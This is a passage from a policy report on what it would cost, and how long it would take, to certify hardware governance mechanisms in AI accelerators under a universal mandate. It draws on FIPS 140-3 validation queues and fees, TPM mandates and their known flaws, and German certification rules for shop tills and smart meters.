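A universal mandate could also require an independent laboratory to test each vendor's mechanism before sale. The nearest model is FIPS 140, the government standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs that encrypt data, sign messages and store keys. Testing a module to this standard can cost $200,000 or more, which is little next to the cost of designing an accelerator. Delays have been a bigger problem, with modules waiting up to two years in 2024 and 2025 before government reviewers opened their files. That queue had mostly cleared by November 2026, but a mandate could bring it back.

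### Why a regulator might want outside tests

Attestation proves that a chip is running firmware its vendor signed. A regulator also needs to know that the firmware and the circuits do what the rule requires. A vendor might have left a debug port open or written a signing routine that leaks part of the key, and the attestation report would look the same.

The vendor has little commercial reason to search hard for such flaws, because the mechanism doesn't benefit most customers, but an owner who wants to smuggle the chip or hide its work has a strong reason to.

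The regulator could accept the vendor's own tests, run tests itself or rely on independent laboratories. For cryptography, the US and Canadian governments chose laboratories in 1995, when they announced the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). Before that, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), each government office assessed encryption products for itself. Every office needed its own expertise, and vendors had to support every evaluation. Countries that enforced a universal mandate would create the same problem unless they accepted each other's test results.

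### From module boundary to certificate

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the CMVP together. The program does not test products itself. It reviews reports from accredited laboratories, of which there were 23 worldwide in October 2025, as Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, told developers. He works at Lightship Security, a testing company. Under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, a validation has five steps:

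1. The vendor draws a boundary around the module, which can be a program, a whole device or one block of a chip. The requirements apply to what lies inside that line.
2. The laboratory feeds set inputs to the encryption and signature algorithms and compares the outputs with known answers. It also checks the source of random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can often work out the keys.
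3. The laboratory goes through the standard's requirements one at a time, using the design documents, the source code and tests of the module itself. The vendor has to fix anything that fails.
4. The laboratory sends its report to the CMVP, where it waits for a reviewer. The reviewer's comments go back to the laboratory, which has 90 days to answer each round before the program can put the review on hold.
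5. The CMVP publishes a certificate that gives the module's version number and the configuration the laboratory tested. It usually lasts five years.

Lawlor estimated that the whole process takes 13 to 15 months for a module at the lowest security level, with only two to four months spent on testing. He warned that vendors should expect to meet every requirement in full, since the program has no partial pass.

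The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, NIST gives laboratories penalty points for poor reports. A laboratory can get five points if a module turns out to have a security flaw. It can get four for submitting a placeholder, a version that the vendor does not intend to sell, which makes it hard for vendors to reserve a place in the queue with an unfinished chip. If a laboratory gets 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends suspending its accreditation.

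The certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested, so changes require revalidation. If a change does not affect security, the laboratory confirms this and the CMVP updates the certificate. If a change does affect security, the vendor can use a shorter procedure as long as it has changed less than 30% of the module in each of several categories, such as algorithms, self-tests and security services. For example, a vendor that changes two of ten security services qualifies, but one that changes four needs a new full validation.

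These rules would be awkward for a governance mechanism that needs frequent firmware updates. FlexHEG's designers, for example, suggest an update every three months, or 20 over the life of a certificate. If each one made a minor change to the module, NIST's fees would total $50,000, at $2,500 each, and the laboratory would also charge for its work each time. Until each revalidation finished, owners would have to run either an uncertified version or an old one with known flaws.

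### What the four security levels demand

FIPS 140-3 grades modules at four security levels, which are separate from the four levels of governance mechanism. The requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and each security level adds requirements to those of the level below.

| Security level | Protection against someone holding the module | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial parts | Approved algorithms and self-tests |
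| 2 | Coatings or seals that show tampering | Users must prove that their role permits each action |
| 3 | A hard coating or case that is difficult to remove without damage, or circuits that erase keys when someone opens a cover | Users must prove who they are, and the vendor must test individual components |
| 4 | Detection of attempts to break in from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | More than one proof of identity, and a written record of what must be true before and after each component runs |

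The requirements for component tests and written conditions appear in a summary by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory. The requirement for several proofs of identity appears in *FIPS 140-3* by Corsec, a certification consultancy.

A module can also earn a higher level in one area than overall. Apple's Secure Key Store, under review in November 2026, has a label that appears to mean Security Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical protection.

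Security Level 2 would help a governance regulator only if somebody inspected the chips for broken seals. Security Levels 3 and 4 come closer to the protected enclosures of a Level 4 mechanism. From Security Level 2 upwards, hardware needs physical testing, and Lawlor lists shipping and on-site testing among the practical problems. A laboratory can receive a security chip by mail, but testers would probably have to travel to a sealed enclosure with 72 accelerators inside. They would also need at least one expensive enclosure to break into.

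### Reusing a certified block

A vendor can put only an accelerator's root of trust through this process, drawing the boundary around it and leaving out the computing circuits. Qualcomm (2022) did this under the older FIPS 140-2 with the Secure Processing Unit, a block inside one of its Snapdragon laptop chips. Storage companies do this too. The CMVP's list of modules in process on 24 November 2026 includes blocks inside larger chips from KIOXIA, Micron and Samsung.

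If the vendor then puts the same block in another chip, it can apply for what NIST calls a "Port Sub Chip" validation. The laboratory has to do the following:

- confirm that nothing relevant to security has changed in the block;
- repeat the algorithm tests if the vendor has recompiled the block's circuit description for a different part;
- run the full set of regression tests on the new chip after the factory has made it;
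- get a separate validation for the source of random numbers, if it sits inside the block, because its behaviour depends on the surrounding chip;
- check the new chip's physical security, but only at Security Level 1.

The new chip receives a new certificate. NIST charges $2,500 for it, compared with at least $16,000 for a full validation, and puts the application in a separate queue that it expects to move faster.

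Under the physical security rule, a block that earned Security Level 3 for physical protection in one chip does not keep that grade when reused in another, although a Level 4 mechanism has to withstand the owner's access to the chip. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance from September 2025 on reusing physical test evidence, so vendors may be able to avoid repeating some of the testing.

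Companies that license security blocks sell certification as part of the product. Rambus has a FIPS 140-3 certificate for its RT-660 root of trust and claims that this significantly reduces time to market for customers who want a certificate of their own. However, Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating FIPS 140-3*, an article that promotes Rambus's products, notes that the supplier usually has the block tested on a programmable board or a test chip, and that the certificate applies to that build. Even small changes to the enabled algorithms or the interface can put a design outside the certificate. The chip company still has certification work to do, but it starts with a known boundary and existing documents.

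For a universal mandate, this suggests that the regulator should certify a few widely used blocks thoroughly and check only their installation in each accelerator. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, would be an obvious candidate. But each vendor turns Caliptra's source code into circuits for a particular factory process, so the vendor would have to rerun the algorithm and regression tests on every design. It could not finish those tests before the first chips came back from the factory.

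### Fees and estimates

NIST publishes what it charges to review a laboratory's report. The fees for 2026 are:

| Submission | Fee |
|---|---|
| New module, Security Level 1 | $16,000 |
| New module, Security Level 2 | $17,000 |
| New module, Security Level 3 | $17,500 |
| New module, Security Level 4 | $19,000 |
| Update that changes less than 30% of the module's security | $5,500 |
| New validation of a random number source | $5,500 |
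| Port to another chip, vulnerability fix or minor change | $2,500 |

The fee for a new module at Security Level 1 was $6,000 in October 2017, according to NIST's *Archived Notices*. A complicated or badly prepared report costs up to $4,000 more. NIST counts new technology and unusual complexity as grounds for the extra charge, so an early governance mechanism might well incur it.

The laboratories' charges are not public, and NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) tells vendors to ask each laboratory. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* (Menting, July 2025) estimates that FIPS 140-3 certification "can easily reach" $200,000 or more, including NIST's fees, the laboratory and consultants, and takes 18 to 30 months. Menting is an analyst at ABI Research who studies hardware security modules, specialised devices that banks and governments use to store cryptographic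 keys.

At that price, NIST's fee for Security Level 3 is less than 9% of the total. Menting separately estimates that testing the new post-quantum algorithms, which resist attack by quantum computers, costs $100,000 or more and takes 12 to 18 months. A vendor that wanted a governance mechanism to stay secure for a decade would probably need those algorithms too, which brings the estimate to about $300,000. That is 2.5% of the $12 million that engineering a Level 2 mechanism might cost.

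### How the queue grew and shrank

According to a NIST timeline (2019), the CMVP began accepting FIPS 140-3 submissions in September 2020 and stopped taking new FIPS 140-2 modules in April 2022. Vendors had to move to a standard that neither they nor the reviewers had much experience with. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation by the spring of 2024. In figures Corsec also published from a queue-monitoring project, the wait for FIPS 140-3 modules rose from 647 days in October to 728 days the following May, while the wait for FIPS 140-2 modules stayed close to 400 days.

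In February 2024 the CMVP began offering interim certificates for modules that vendors had submitted before that year. These certificates were valid for two years instead of five, and the CMVP issued them by relying more on the laboratory's report and doing less checking of its own. Lawlor judged that the measure had not shortened waits significantly. Menting wrote in July 2025 that the wait before a review could begin was still close to two years.

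Lawlor described a program of about 15 people that issued seven certificates in August and September 2025 while 236 modules were in process. At that rate, the backlog would have taken more than five years to clear. But he also reported a new plan for reviewers to look closely at only part of the report for some modules, such as simple software. The forecast was a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and none by the middle of 2026.

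The first part of the forecast was too optimistic for two modules that entered the queue before the plan, since both were still waiting at the end of 2025, after more than six months. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a website that saves copies of the CMVP's lists, shows that a security engine in Amazon's servers waited 329 days from May 2025 before review began, then took only 48 days to reach the final stage. An Intel module waited 250 days from June 2025 and then took 91 days, according to sec-certs.

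In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026), the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, still described a big backlog, with 285 modules in active review and 234 in laboratory testing. It gave the total as 521, although these add up to 519. More modules were in review than Lawlor reported for the previous September.

By 24 November 2026 the NIST list had fallen to 182 modules, of which it names 174. They stood as follows:

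| Status | Modules |
|---|---|
| Under review | 72 |
| Laboratory answering the reviewer's comments | 50 |
| CMVP considering the laboratory's answers | 20 |
| Waiting for the laboratory to resubmit | 15 |
| Waiting for review to begin | 12 |
| Final stage, or payment of fees | 5 |

Eight of the 12 modules waiting for review had waited less than a month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had waited since 2025. NIST does not start a review until the laboratory has paid the fee, so a missing payment might explain those delays. None of the 72 modules under review had been at that stage for more than four months.

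The forecast therefore seems to have come true a few months late, at least for the wait before review. A vendor that submitted a well-prepared module in November 2026 could reasonably hope for a certificate in three to six months. By then, much of the remaining delay came from the time laboratories and vendors took to answer comments. Cisco's laboratory, for example, had been answering comments on one family of routers since January.

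The improvement depends partly on lighter reviews. A regulator who wanted assurance that the mechanisms would withstand determined owners would presumably want more scrutiny than simple software gets, and a 15-person program would take longer to provide it. A universal mandate with a single deadline would also recreate the conditions of 2020 to 2024, when many vendors had to meet an unfamiliar standard at the same time.

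### The end of FIPS 140-2

On 22 September 2026, NIST moved all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its Historical List. NIST says agencies may keep using those modules, but only in existing systems. Before the deadline, the security company Keyfactor warned in a blog post, *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*, that vendors without an active certificate were "effectively locked out" of new federal purchases. It added that companies not yet in the queue had already run out of time, since validation took 18 to 30 months.

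Early certificates gave some companies an advantage. Menting found in July 2025 that only two makers of hardware security modules, Thales and Marvell, had both a FIPS 140-3 certificate and validated post-quantum algorithms. She expected buyers in the first round of purchases to favour companies that already had certificates. Securosys, Utimaco, Futurex and IBM were among those still working towards FIPS 140-3. All four still had modules in process on NIST's list 16 months later, though some of these may be newer products.

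FedRAMP gave cloud companies three options if their replacement module was not ready. They could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on the old module, or move to the new one before it was certified. Companies have to track the last two as open vulnerabilities, and FedRAMP declined to advise on which to choose. This is less strict than the CMVP's manual, under which data encrypted with an unvalidated module counts as unprotected.

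Regulators of AI chips could face the same choice if certificates ran late. They could stop sales, which would punish vendors for the reviewers' delay, or allow sales of uncertified chips, some of which might have flaws. A cloud company can replace a software module after an approval fails, but a faulty circuit in an accelerator remains for as long as the chip is in use.

### Common Criteria and S.A.F.E.

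Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating product security. The vendor states what its product protects and against whom, and a licensed laboratory tests that claim. A national authority then certifies the result. Evaluations run from assurance level 1 to 7, and the higher levels require more design evidence and stronger simulated attacks. Governments and industry groups can write a protection profile, a standard list of requirements for one type of product.

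This flexibility would make Common Criteria a better fit than FIPS 140 for a governance mechanism. A profile for AI accelerators could require the location check to reject a replayed reply, or the usage meter to survive a power cut. But someone would have to write the profile, and companies with very different architectures would have to agree that they could meet it. Lawlor notes that Common Criteria evaluations use FIPS certificates, so a vendor that needed both could reuse part of the work.

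Common Criteria evaluations have no standard price, because laboratories quote for each job and each national authority has its own procedures. A high-level evaluation that included attacks on the chip would probably cost more than the $200,000 estimate for FIPS 140-3, since the laboratory would have to search for weaknesses as well as check requirements.

Large data-centre customers have their own approach, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs the program. An independent reviewer examines a device's design and firmware so that customers don't each have to commission an audit. NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra for Microsoft under the program's rules in August and September 2023 and wrote a 71-page report.

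Two months is much shorter than any FIPS 140-3 validation, partly because no government office has to approve the result. A review of this kind also looks for mistakes in the code, which matter more to a governance regulator than conformity with a checklist. But the customer who wants the review is a cloud company buying chips for its own data centres, and it wants to keep attackers out. NCC Group examined an early version of Caliptra, so later versions and each accelerator that includes the block would need further review.

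### The price of waiting

If certification costs $200,000 and a vendor sells 10,000 accelerators of one design, it adds $20 per chip, or 0.1% of a $20,000 price. If certification delays the chip's release, the lost sales cost far more.

The table below uses the schedule and prices from the earlier example of a delayed launch, but with 10,000 chips instead of 50,000. The first chips come back from the factory six months before the planned launch, and the vendor expects to sell the same number each month for two years, at a gross profit of $12,000 per chip. In this example, the next generation arrives on schedule, certification starts when the first chips arrive, and the regulator allows no sales without a certificate.

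| Time to certificate | Launch delay | Gross profit lost | Loss per planned chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, with a short queue | None | None | None |
| 13 months, Lawlor's lower figure | 7 months | $35 million | $3,500 |
| 18 months, Menting's lower figure | 12 months | $60 million | $6,000 |
| 30 months, Menting's upper figure | 24 months | $120 million | $12,000 |

In the last row, the certificate arrives as the next generation replaces the chip, so the vendor never sells the chip. Vendors could shorten these times by preparing documents and testing algorithms in simulation before the first chips arrive. Menting and Lawlor's estimates also date from 2025, when the queue was longer.

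A regulator could remove most of the loss by certifying the security block in advance on a test chip and letting vendors sell accelerators while the laboratory finishes checking how they installed it. The regulator would have to accept that a few flawed chips would reach customers before anyone noticed.

### Where the precedent fits badly

FIPS 140 certification covers cryptographic modules. A certificate for an accelerator's root of trust would give good evidence that the root of trust signs reports correctly and keeps its keys apart from other circuits. It would not show that a usage meter counts correctly or that a throttle works when the allowance runs out, because those functions would be outside the module. Vendors also have an incentive to keep the module's boundary small. Lawlor advises them to choose the "smallest usable boundary" and warns that a larger one earns no extra marks.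 Under a mandate, the regulator would therefore have to set the boundary.

US federal agencies must use FIPS 140 validated modules wherever they need cryptographic protection, and Canada recommends the same to its departments, but private buyers can ignore the standard. A vendor that finds the process too slow can give up government sales and still sell to everyone else. Under a universal mandate, the validation queue that kept some products out of federal purchasing in 2024 would have kept them off the market altogether.

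A more basic difference is that the owner of a FIPS-validated device normally wants it to be secure and will look after it. Corsec notes that FIPS 140-3 requires every module to have a "crypto officer", the role responsible for managing it, and a service that erases its keys. For a governance mechanism, the owner would naturally fill that role, even though the mechanism has to withstand the owner. Security Levels 3 and 4 make physical attack harder, but testing laboratories check modules against fixed requirements and do not try to reproduce what a government with its own chip laboratories could do to thousands of accelerators over several years.

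The record on nationality is more encouraging for a universal rule. The CMVP validates modules from any company in any country, according to a 2018 notice in NIST's archive. Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision had modules in process in November 2026. The notice adds that a certificate does not entitle a company to sell to the US government, and the 2018 law cited in the notice restricts federal purchases from Hikvision by name.

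Chinese companies evidently submit products to a scheme run by the United States and Canada when a certificate is useful to them. They would take a larger risk if they had to show a foreign laboratory the design of a mechanism that reports on their customers or could switch off their customers' chips.

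## What earlier mandates for security hardware cost

Three other requirements applied to ordinary products, not just government purchases. Microsoft made the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) a condition for new Windows PCs, and Germany required certified security devices in shop tills and smart electricity meters. The TPM added at most a few dollars to the cost of a PC, and most business PCs already had one when the requirement came in. In Germany the certified devices were not ready on time. Tax offices tolerated tills without them for up to 15 months, and the compulsory meter rollout began about three years late.

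### A standard the industry wrote for itself

A TPM keeps keys away from the rest of the PC and records measurements of the software that runs as the machine starts. In BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, for example, the TPM releases the decryption key only if the measurements match an earlier snapshot, so a thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot read it (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, *fTPM*, 2016). A TPM can also sign its measurements for a remote checker, which makes it the PC equivalent of a Level 2 mechanism.

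Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* describes TPMs as passive parts that receive commands and return responses, so their price doesn't indicate what the usage limits in Level 3 would cost.

Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the alliance behind the standard in 1999 and had released version 1.0 by 30 January 2001, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001). IBM was already putting encryption chips in its business desktops. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that started with 14 companies, took over the specification in 2003. By June 2004 Atmel, Infineon and National Semiconductor were selling TPMs, and IBM, HP and Fujitsu were shipping PCs that contained them, according to a briefing by the Trusted Computing Group (2004).

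The trade publication eWeek reported a forecast that TPM shipments would grow from about 20 million in 2005 to more than 250 million by 2010. Suppliers were already building the TPM into network chips and other parts that a PC needed anyway. A Lenovo manager said the TPM cost "almost nothing" and predicted that including one would become cheaper than leaving it out. PC makers worried more about the software, which a Gateway executive called "cryptic at best".

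### The Defense Department's purchasing rule

The first such mandate came from the US Army. Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) describes an upcoming rule requiring a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in every Army computer. The Army had bought its first Dell and Gateway laptops with TPM 1.2 a few months earlier.

The whole Department of Defense followed on 3 July 2007. *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) required the department's offices, effective immediately, to buy new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers with a TPM of version 1.2 or higher "where such technology is available". An office that bought a computer without one, when a version with one existed, had to justify the purchase in writing.

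The rule probably cost suppliers very little, even though it had no notice period, because, according to Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007), TPMs were already in "virtually all computers" shipped to companies and governments. The department was also buying TPMs before it needed them, since the memo refers to encryption products that had not yet emerged.

The availability clause let the market determine what a vendor had to do, much like the Chip Security Act's limit to "feasible and appropriate" techniques. The purchasing rule has lasted; according to NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), the department still requires a TPM in many devices that hold credentials or stored data.

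### Microsoft's requirement for new PCs

Microsoft's rule took effect on 28 July 2016, 17 years after IBM's first chips. It required manufacturers to include TPM 2.0, switched on by default, in every new model that ran a desktop edition of Windows. The rule also applied to existing models that received a major hardware update, such as a new processor. TPM 2.0 remained optional for most servers and for IoT Core, an edition of Windows for small devices.

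Microsoft said it would enforce the TPM requirement through its hardware certification programme, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices*. No government was involved. TechRadar noted that many business machines already had TPMs but fewer consumer PCs did, so the burden fell mainly on cheaper products.

Manufacturers could keep selling existing models unchanged and knew about the requirement while designing new ones. Accelerator vendors would need similar notice to avoid late launches.

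Microsoft also let manufacturers choose how to implement the TPM. They could solder a separate chip to the motherboard, choose a processor or chipset with dedicated TPM circuits, or run the TPM as firmware in a protected mode of the main processor. Windows treats all three the same way.

### What a TPM costs

STMicroelectronics sells a separate TPM chip, the *ST33HTPH2032AHD1*, with Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates. In May 2026, the company charged $3.93 for one and $2.27 each for 500. In June 2026, the distributor DigiKey listed an Infineon TPM, the *SLB9672XU20FW1524XTMA1*, at $4.23 for one and $2.27 each for 5,000. PC makers order far more and presumably pay less.

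The $2.27 price is within the $1.70 to $2.90 estimated above for the silicon needed to add a root of trust to a large accelerator. It is less than half a percent of the price of a $500 laptop and 0.006% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator.

The chip price already includes the supplier's share of design and certification, which is small because so many PCs use the same few parts. In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) counted 85 certificates for TPM 2.0 products, 58 under Common Criteria and 27 under FIPS 140. If each had cost $200,000, the total would be $17 million, or about 7 cents per chip when spread over 250 million chips, a single year's shipments in the 2005 forecast. Common Criteria evaluations probably cost more, but even if the average were several times higher, the cost per chip would be well under a dollar.

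A TPM implemented in firmware needs no separate chip. *fTPM vs dTPM* (2021), by the firmware company 3mdeb, calls this version "drastically cheaper" and notes that it takes up no board space. The firmware TPM that Raj and colleagues built at Microsoft ran in millions of phones and tablets and was much faster than separate TPM chips.

The firmware TPM still required extra work because the protected mode of the Arm processors the team used had no secure storage, reliable source of random numbers or secure clock. The team had to use other hardware for some of these functions and change how a few TPM commands worked. They describe the resulting security as "similar, although not identical" to that of a TPM chip. The vendor of an accelerator with no protected mode would have to add circuits before it could save money with firmware.

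The cheapest TPMs were also not certified. Svenda and colleagues found no certificate under either scheme for the firmware TPMs from Intel and AMD, or for Pluton, a Microsoft security design built into some processors. Windows accepts them without one. Much of the TPM's reputation for low cost therefore comes from a rule that did not require an outside laboratory's approval. When vendors did seek certificates, the first chips certified to a new revision of the specification appeared about two years after that revision was published.

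A $2.27 chip soldered next to each accelerator might be a cheap way to comply with a universal mandate, but it would be weak against the owner, who can reach the wires between the two. Attackers have read keys from the equivalent wires on PCs, and Svenda and colleagues describe a device that sits between a TPM and its socket and falsifies the measurements as they pass. A root of trust inside the accelerator has no such exposed wires.

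### Flaws in certified chips

Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) showed in *ROCA* that a widely used Infineon code library generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern. RSA is a method of encryption and signing whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. The pattern made factoring the number much easier, and an attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the device.

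The flaw had been in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria since at least 2012. Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about it in February 2017 and published it on 16 October, once Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had prepared fixes. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the real number could be a hundred or even a thousand times higher.

Breaking one 2048-bit key, the length TPMs used, would cost $20,000 to $40,000 on rented computers. Few thieves would pay that to get into a stolen laptop, but a smuggler might pay it to fool the location checks on a $40,000 accelerator. An attacker who owned the computers would pay only for electricity, which could be less than $1,000 per key.

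Later work found more weaknesses. *TPM-FAIL* measured how long TPMs took to sign messages and worked out their private keys from the small differences. On an Intel firmware TPM, this took about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes. On an STMicroelectronics chip with a Common Criteria certificate, it took fewer than 40,000 signatures. Svenda and colleagues then found that nine signatures were enough to recover a key from some older Intel firmware TPMs. Updating the firmware does not protect the key if an attacker has kept nine signatures from before the update.

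Certification did not prevent these failures, and the certificates did not help much afterwards. Svenda and colleagues searched the public documents of selected TPMs for any mention of changes vendors had made in response to known flaws, and found none.

None of this adds much to the purchase price of a PC. The cost comes later, when vendors write fixes and owners install them and replace keys. Under a universal mandate, the regulator would also have to decide whether to keep trusting reports from a whole generation of accelerators. Revoking the old keys would make honest owners' chips fail their checks until the vendor installed new ones.

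### Older PCs and foreign markets

When Microsoft announced Windows 11 in 2021, it made TPM 2.0 a condition for upgrading, which moved part of the cost from manufacturers to owners. The 2016 rule had applied only to companies that sold complete PCs. Tom's Hardware's *Shut Out of Windows 11* found that many motherboards sold separately came with the TPM switched off, and that some recent high-end chips lacked one. Owners of PCs with processors from the previous three to five years could often turn on the TPM by changing a setting.

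Others could not, although Microsoft's separate list of supported processors also excluded many machines. Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) told these owners to stay on Windows 10, which Microsoft would support until 14 October 2025. They had about four years before they had to replace a working PC or use it without free updates.

A regulator could treat old accelerators the same way, for example by letting owners run them until a fixed date. But a four-year transition would probably outlast most of the accelerators it covered.

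Some governments did not want foreign TPMs. China restricted foreign encryption products and promoted its own equivalent of the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module, and PC makers sold machines there with a different configuration. Separate configurations were harder to avoid with TPM 1.2 because its algorithms were fixed. TPM 2.0 lets manufacturers use other algorithms, including Chinese ones, and Microsoft expected this to reduce the need for special configurations in certain countries.

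Allowing a choice of algorithms would solve only part of the problem for a universal mandate. A Chinese TPM protects a Chinese user's keys, and nobody abroad has to trust its reports. But a foreign regulator would have to trust the reports from a governance mechanism, relying on certificates from a Chinese manufacturer.

### Germany's tills

German tax authorities had long suspected that some shops and restaurants used software to delete sales from their tills. Parliament responded with a law of 22 December 2016. From 1 January 2020, electronic tills had to have a certified technical security device, which signs the record of each sale and gives it a serial number. Deleting a sale later leaves a visible gap in the numbers. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certifies the devices.

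Businesses had three years' notice, but the device makers did not have certificates in time. The BSI issued the first one, to the storage company Swissbit, in December 2019. Expecting this delay, the Federal Ministry of Finance had told tax offices on 6 November 2019 not to object to tills without a device until 30 September 2020.

By that date about four makers had certified hardware. Many retail chains wanted a cloud service instead, in which a remote server does the signing for hundreds of tills, but those services took longer to certify. Most German states gave businesses until 31 March 2021 if they had already ordered a device or were waiting for a cloud service. The finance ministry opposed this extension, so for six months the federal and state authorities disagreed about whether a shop without a device was breaking the rules.

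The government estimated in 2016 that businesses would spend about €470 million on new equipment and conversions, and about €106 million a year after that. If the law affected around two million tills, that initial cost comes to about €235 each. The devices sold for roughly €150 to €300, around a hundred times the price of a TPM, but they included storage for the signed records and a certificate for several years of use. Most came as a USB stick or memory card, so till makers could add one without redesigning their hardware, though they still had to change their software.

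Until the end of 2022, the law also let a business keep using a till bought after 25 November 2010 if the till met the earlier rules and its owner could not upgrade it. Traders could also keep using a plain cash drawer, because the law did not require anyone to own an electronic till.

### Germany's smart meters

A smart-meter gateway collects readings from an electricity meter and sends them to the companies entitled to them. It can also pass commands to equipment such as solar panels. German legislators worried about attacks on the power grid and about what detailed readings reveal about a household, so a law of 29 August 2016 allowed only gateways that the BSI had certified. Gateways needed a Common Criteria certificate at assurance level 4 with additional tests for weaknesses, and they had to reach installers through a secured delivery chain.

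The law scheduled the compulsory rollout to start in 2017 with users of more than 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, mostly businesses. But the duty to install would begin only when the BSI found that at least three independent companies were offering certified gateways, because legislators did not want to force millions of customers to buy from a monopoly.

Power Plus Communications received the first certificate in December 2018, Sagemcom Dr. Neuhaus the second in September 2019, and EMH metering the third that December. The BSI formally started the rollout in February 2020. The first two companies had to wait for competitors to be certified before anyone was obliged to buy their product, and Power Plus Communications waited more than a year.

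In March 2021 the higher administrative court in Münster suspended the BSI's order as probably unlawful, because the certified gateways did not meet all the law's requirements for working with other equipment. Parliament changed the law twice. The second revision, in May 2023, dropped the three-company condition and made large-scale installation compulsory from 2025.

| | Tills | Smart meters |
|---|---|---|
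| Law passed | December 2016 | August 2016 |
| Planned start | 1 January 2020 | 2017 |
| First certificate | December 2019 | December 2018 |
| Actual start | October 2020, or up to April 2021 in most states | February 2020, suspended March 2021, compulsory again from 2025 |
| Certified makers at the actual start | About four | Three |
| Cost per unit | Roughly €150 to €300 for the device | Up to €100 a year for a home using 6,000 to 10,000 kWh |

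The meter figure, about €1,000 over ten years, is the most that an operator could originally charge. It is what the customer paid, and it covers installation and running costs as well as the gateway, so it is not a hardware price.

The two laws handled the risk of late certificates differently. The till law had a fixed date, so officials had to excuse the businesses that missed it. The meter law waited for the suppliers, so nobody broke the rules, but the delay had no limit. A regulator of AI chips would face the same choice, and the meter law's three-company condition would be especially awkward to copy. NVIDIA might be certified years before two rivals, and the mandate would not start until they caught up, which would give them a reason to go slowly.

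### The comparison with AI chips

| | TPM | German tills | German smart meters | Universal mandate on AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the function | PC industry and business customers | Tax authorities | Government and grid operators | Regulators; cloud customers want attestation |
| Was the owner treated as an attacker? | Mostly not | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Units sharing the fixed cost | Hundreds of millions | Around two million | Millions | Millions for NVIDIA, thousands for small vendors |
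| Certified suppliers | Three chipmakers, plus Microsoft for virtual TPMs | One at the planned start | None at the planned start | None yet |
| Cheap implementations allowed? | Yes, in uncertified firmware | Cloud signing, but only if certified | No | Undecided |

Customer demand would reduce the added cost of a mandate only at Level 2. Companies bought TPMs to protect their own data, and some cloud customers want attestation from accelerators for the same reason, so part of the cost would arise even without a mandate. Customers don't buy accelerators for their ability to shut themselves down, so at Levels 3 and 4 vendors would be like the German till makers, who had to add a device that their customers wanted only because the law required it.

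The TPM is a poor guide to an accelerator's cost because it protects its owner from thieves and malicious software, whereas a governance mechanism has to withstand its owner. The German till is a much closer comparison, because the shopkeeper who bought it has the most to gain from defeating it. The till's security device cannot record a sale that the shopkeeper never enters, so the law also requires businesses to give every customer a receipt and allows tax inspectors to arrive unannounced. An accelerator's owner could likewise disconnect it, so a mandate would need inspections as well as hardware. The inspections would cost money every year, and that cost would not appear in a vendor's accounts.

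Fixed costs are also spread over fewer units for accelerators than for TPMs, at least for small vendors. The $12 million assumed earlier for engineering and maintaining a root of trust would cost 5 cents per unit across 250 million TPMs and $240 per unit across 50,000 accelerators. But $240 is 1.2% of the price of a $20,000 accelerator, while a €200 till device was a much larger share of the price of a simple till.

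The German cases are most discouraging on supply. Till makers and meter operators had to wait for certified devices even though they could buy them finished from other companies. Accelerator vendors would have a harder time, because even a certified shared block such as Caliptra needs testing again in each vendor's chip, and the FIPS 140 queue shows that reviewers, like suppliers, can run late.

Allowing cheap implementations probably reduced the TPM's cost more than anything else did, and it is the factor a regulator controls most directly. Microsoft could accept uncertified firmware because a weak TPM mainly hurts the PC's owner, but a weak governance mechanism helps an owner who wants to cheat. The flaws in Intel's firmware TPMs show that cheating might take little effort. A rule that accepted firmware would cost vendors with protected processors almost nothing, and would suit location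 checks aimed at ordinary smugglers. The certified devices in Germany are a better guide to the price and delay of usage limits that have to withstand a government.

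## The burden on startups

A fixed cost is a hundred times higher per chip for a startup that sells 10,000 accelerators of one design than for a vendor that sells a million. The best-funded startups could probably afford a Level 2 mechanism under a universal mandate, and at least one already sells chips with a root of trust. Level 3 could take most of the profit on a small vendor's chip. A regulator could reduce the burden in several ways, but most would leave some chips without the mechanism.

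### The same $20 million at different volumes

Suppose a mandate adds $20 million to the cost of engineering and certifying one accelerator. This illustrative figure is higher than the $12 million estimated above for adding a root of trust and maintaining it for five years, to allow for certification, location servers and mistakes. The table also uses illustrative prices of $40,000 for a large data-centre GPU, $20,000 for a startup's data-centre chip and $5,000 for a smaller card.

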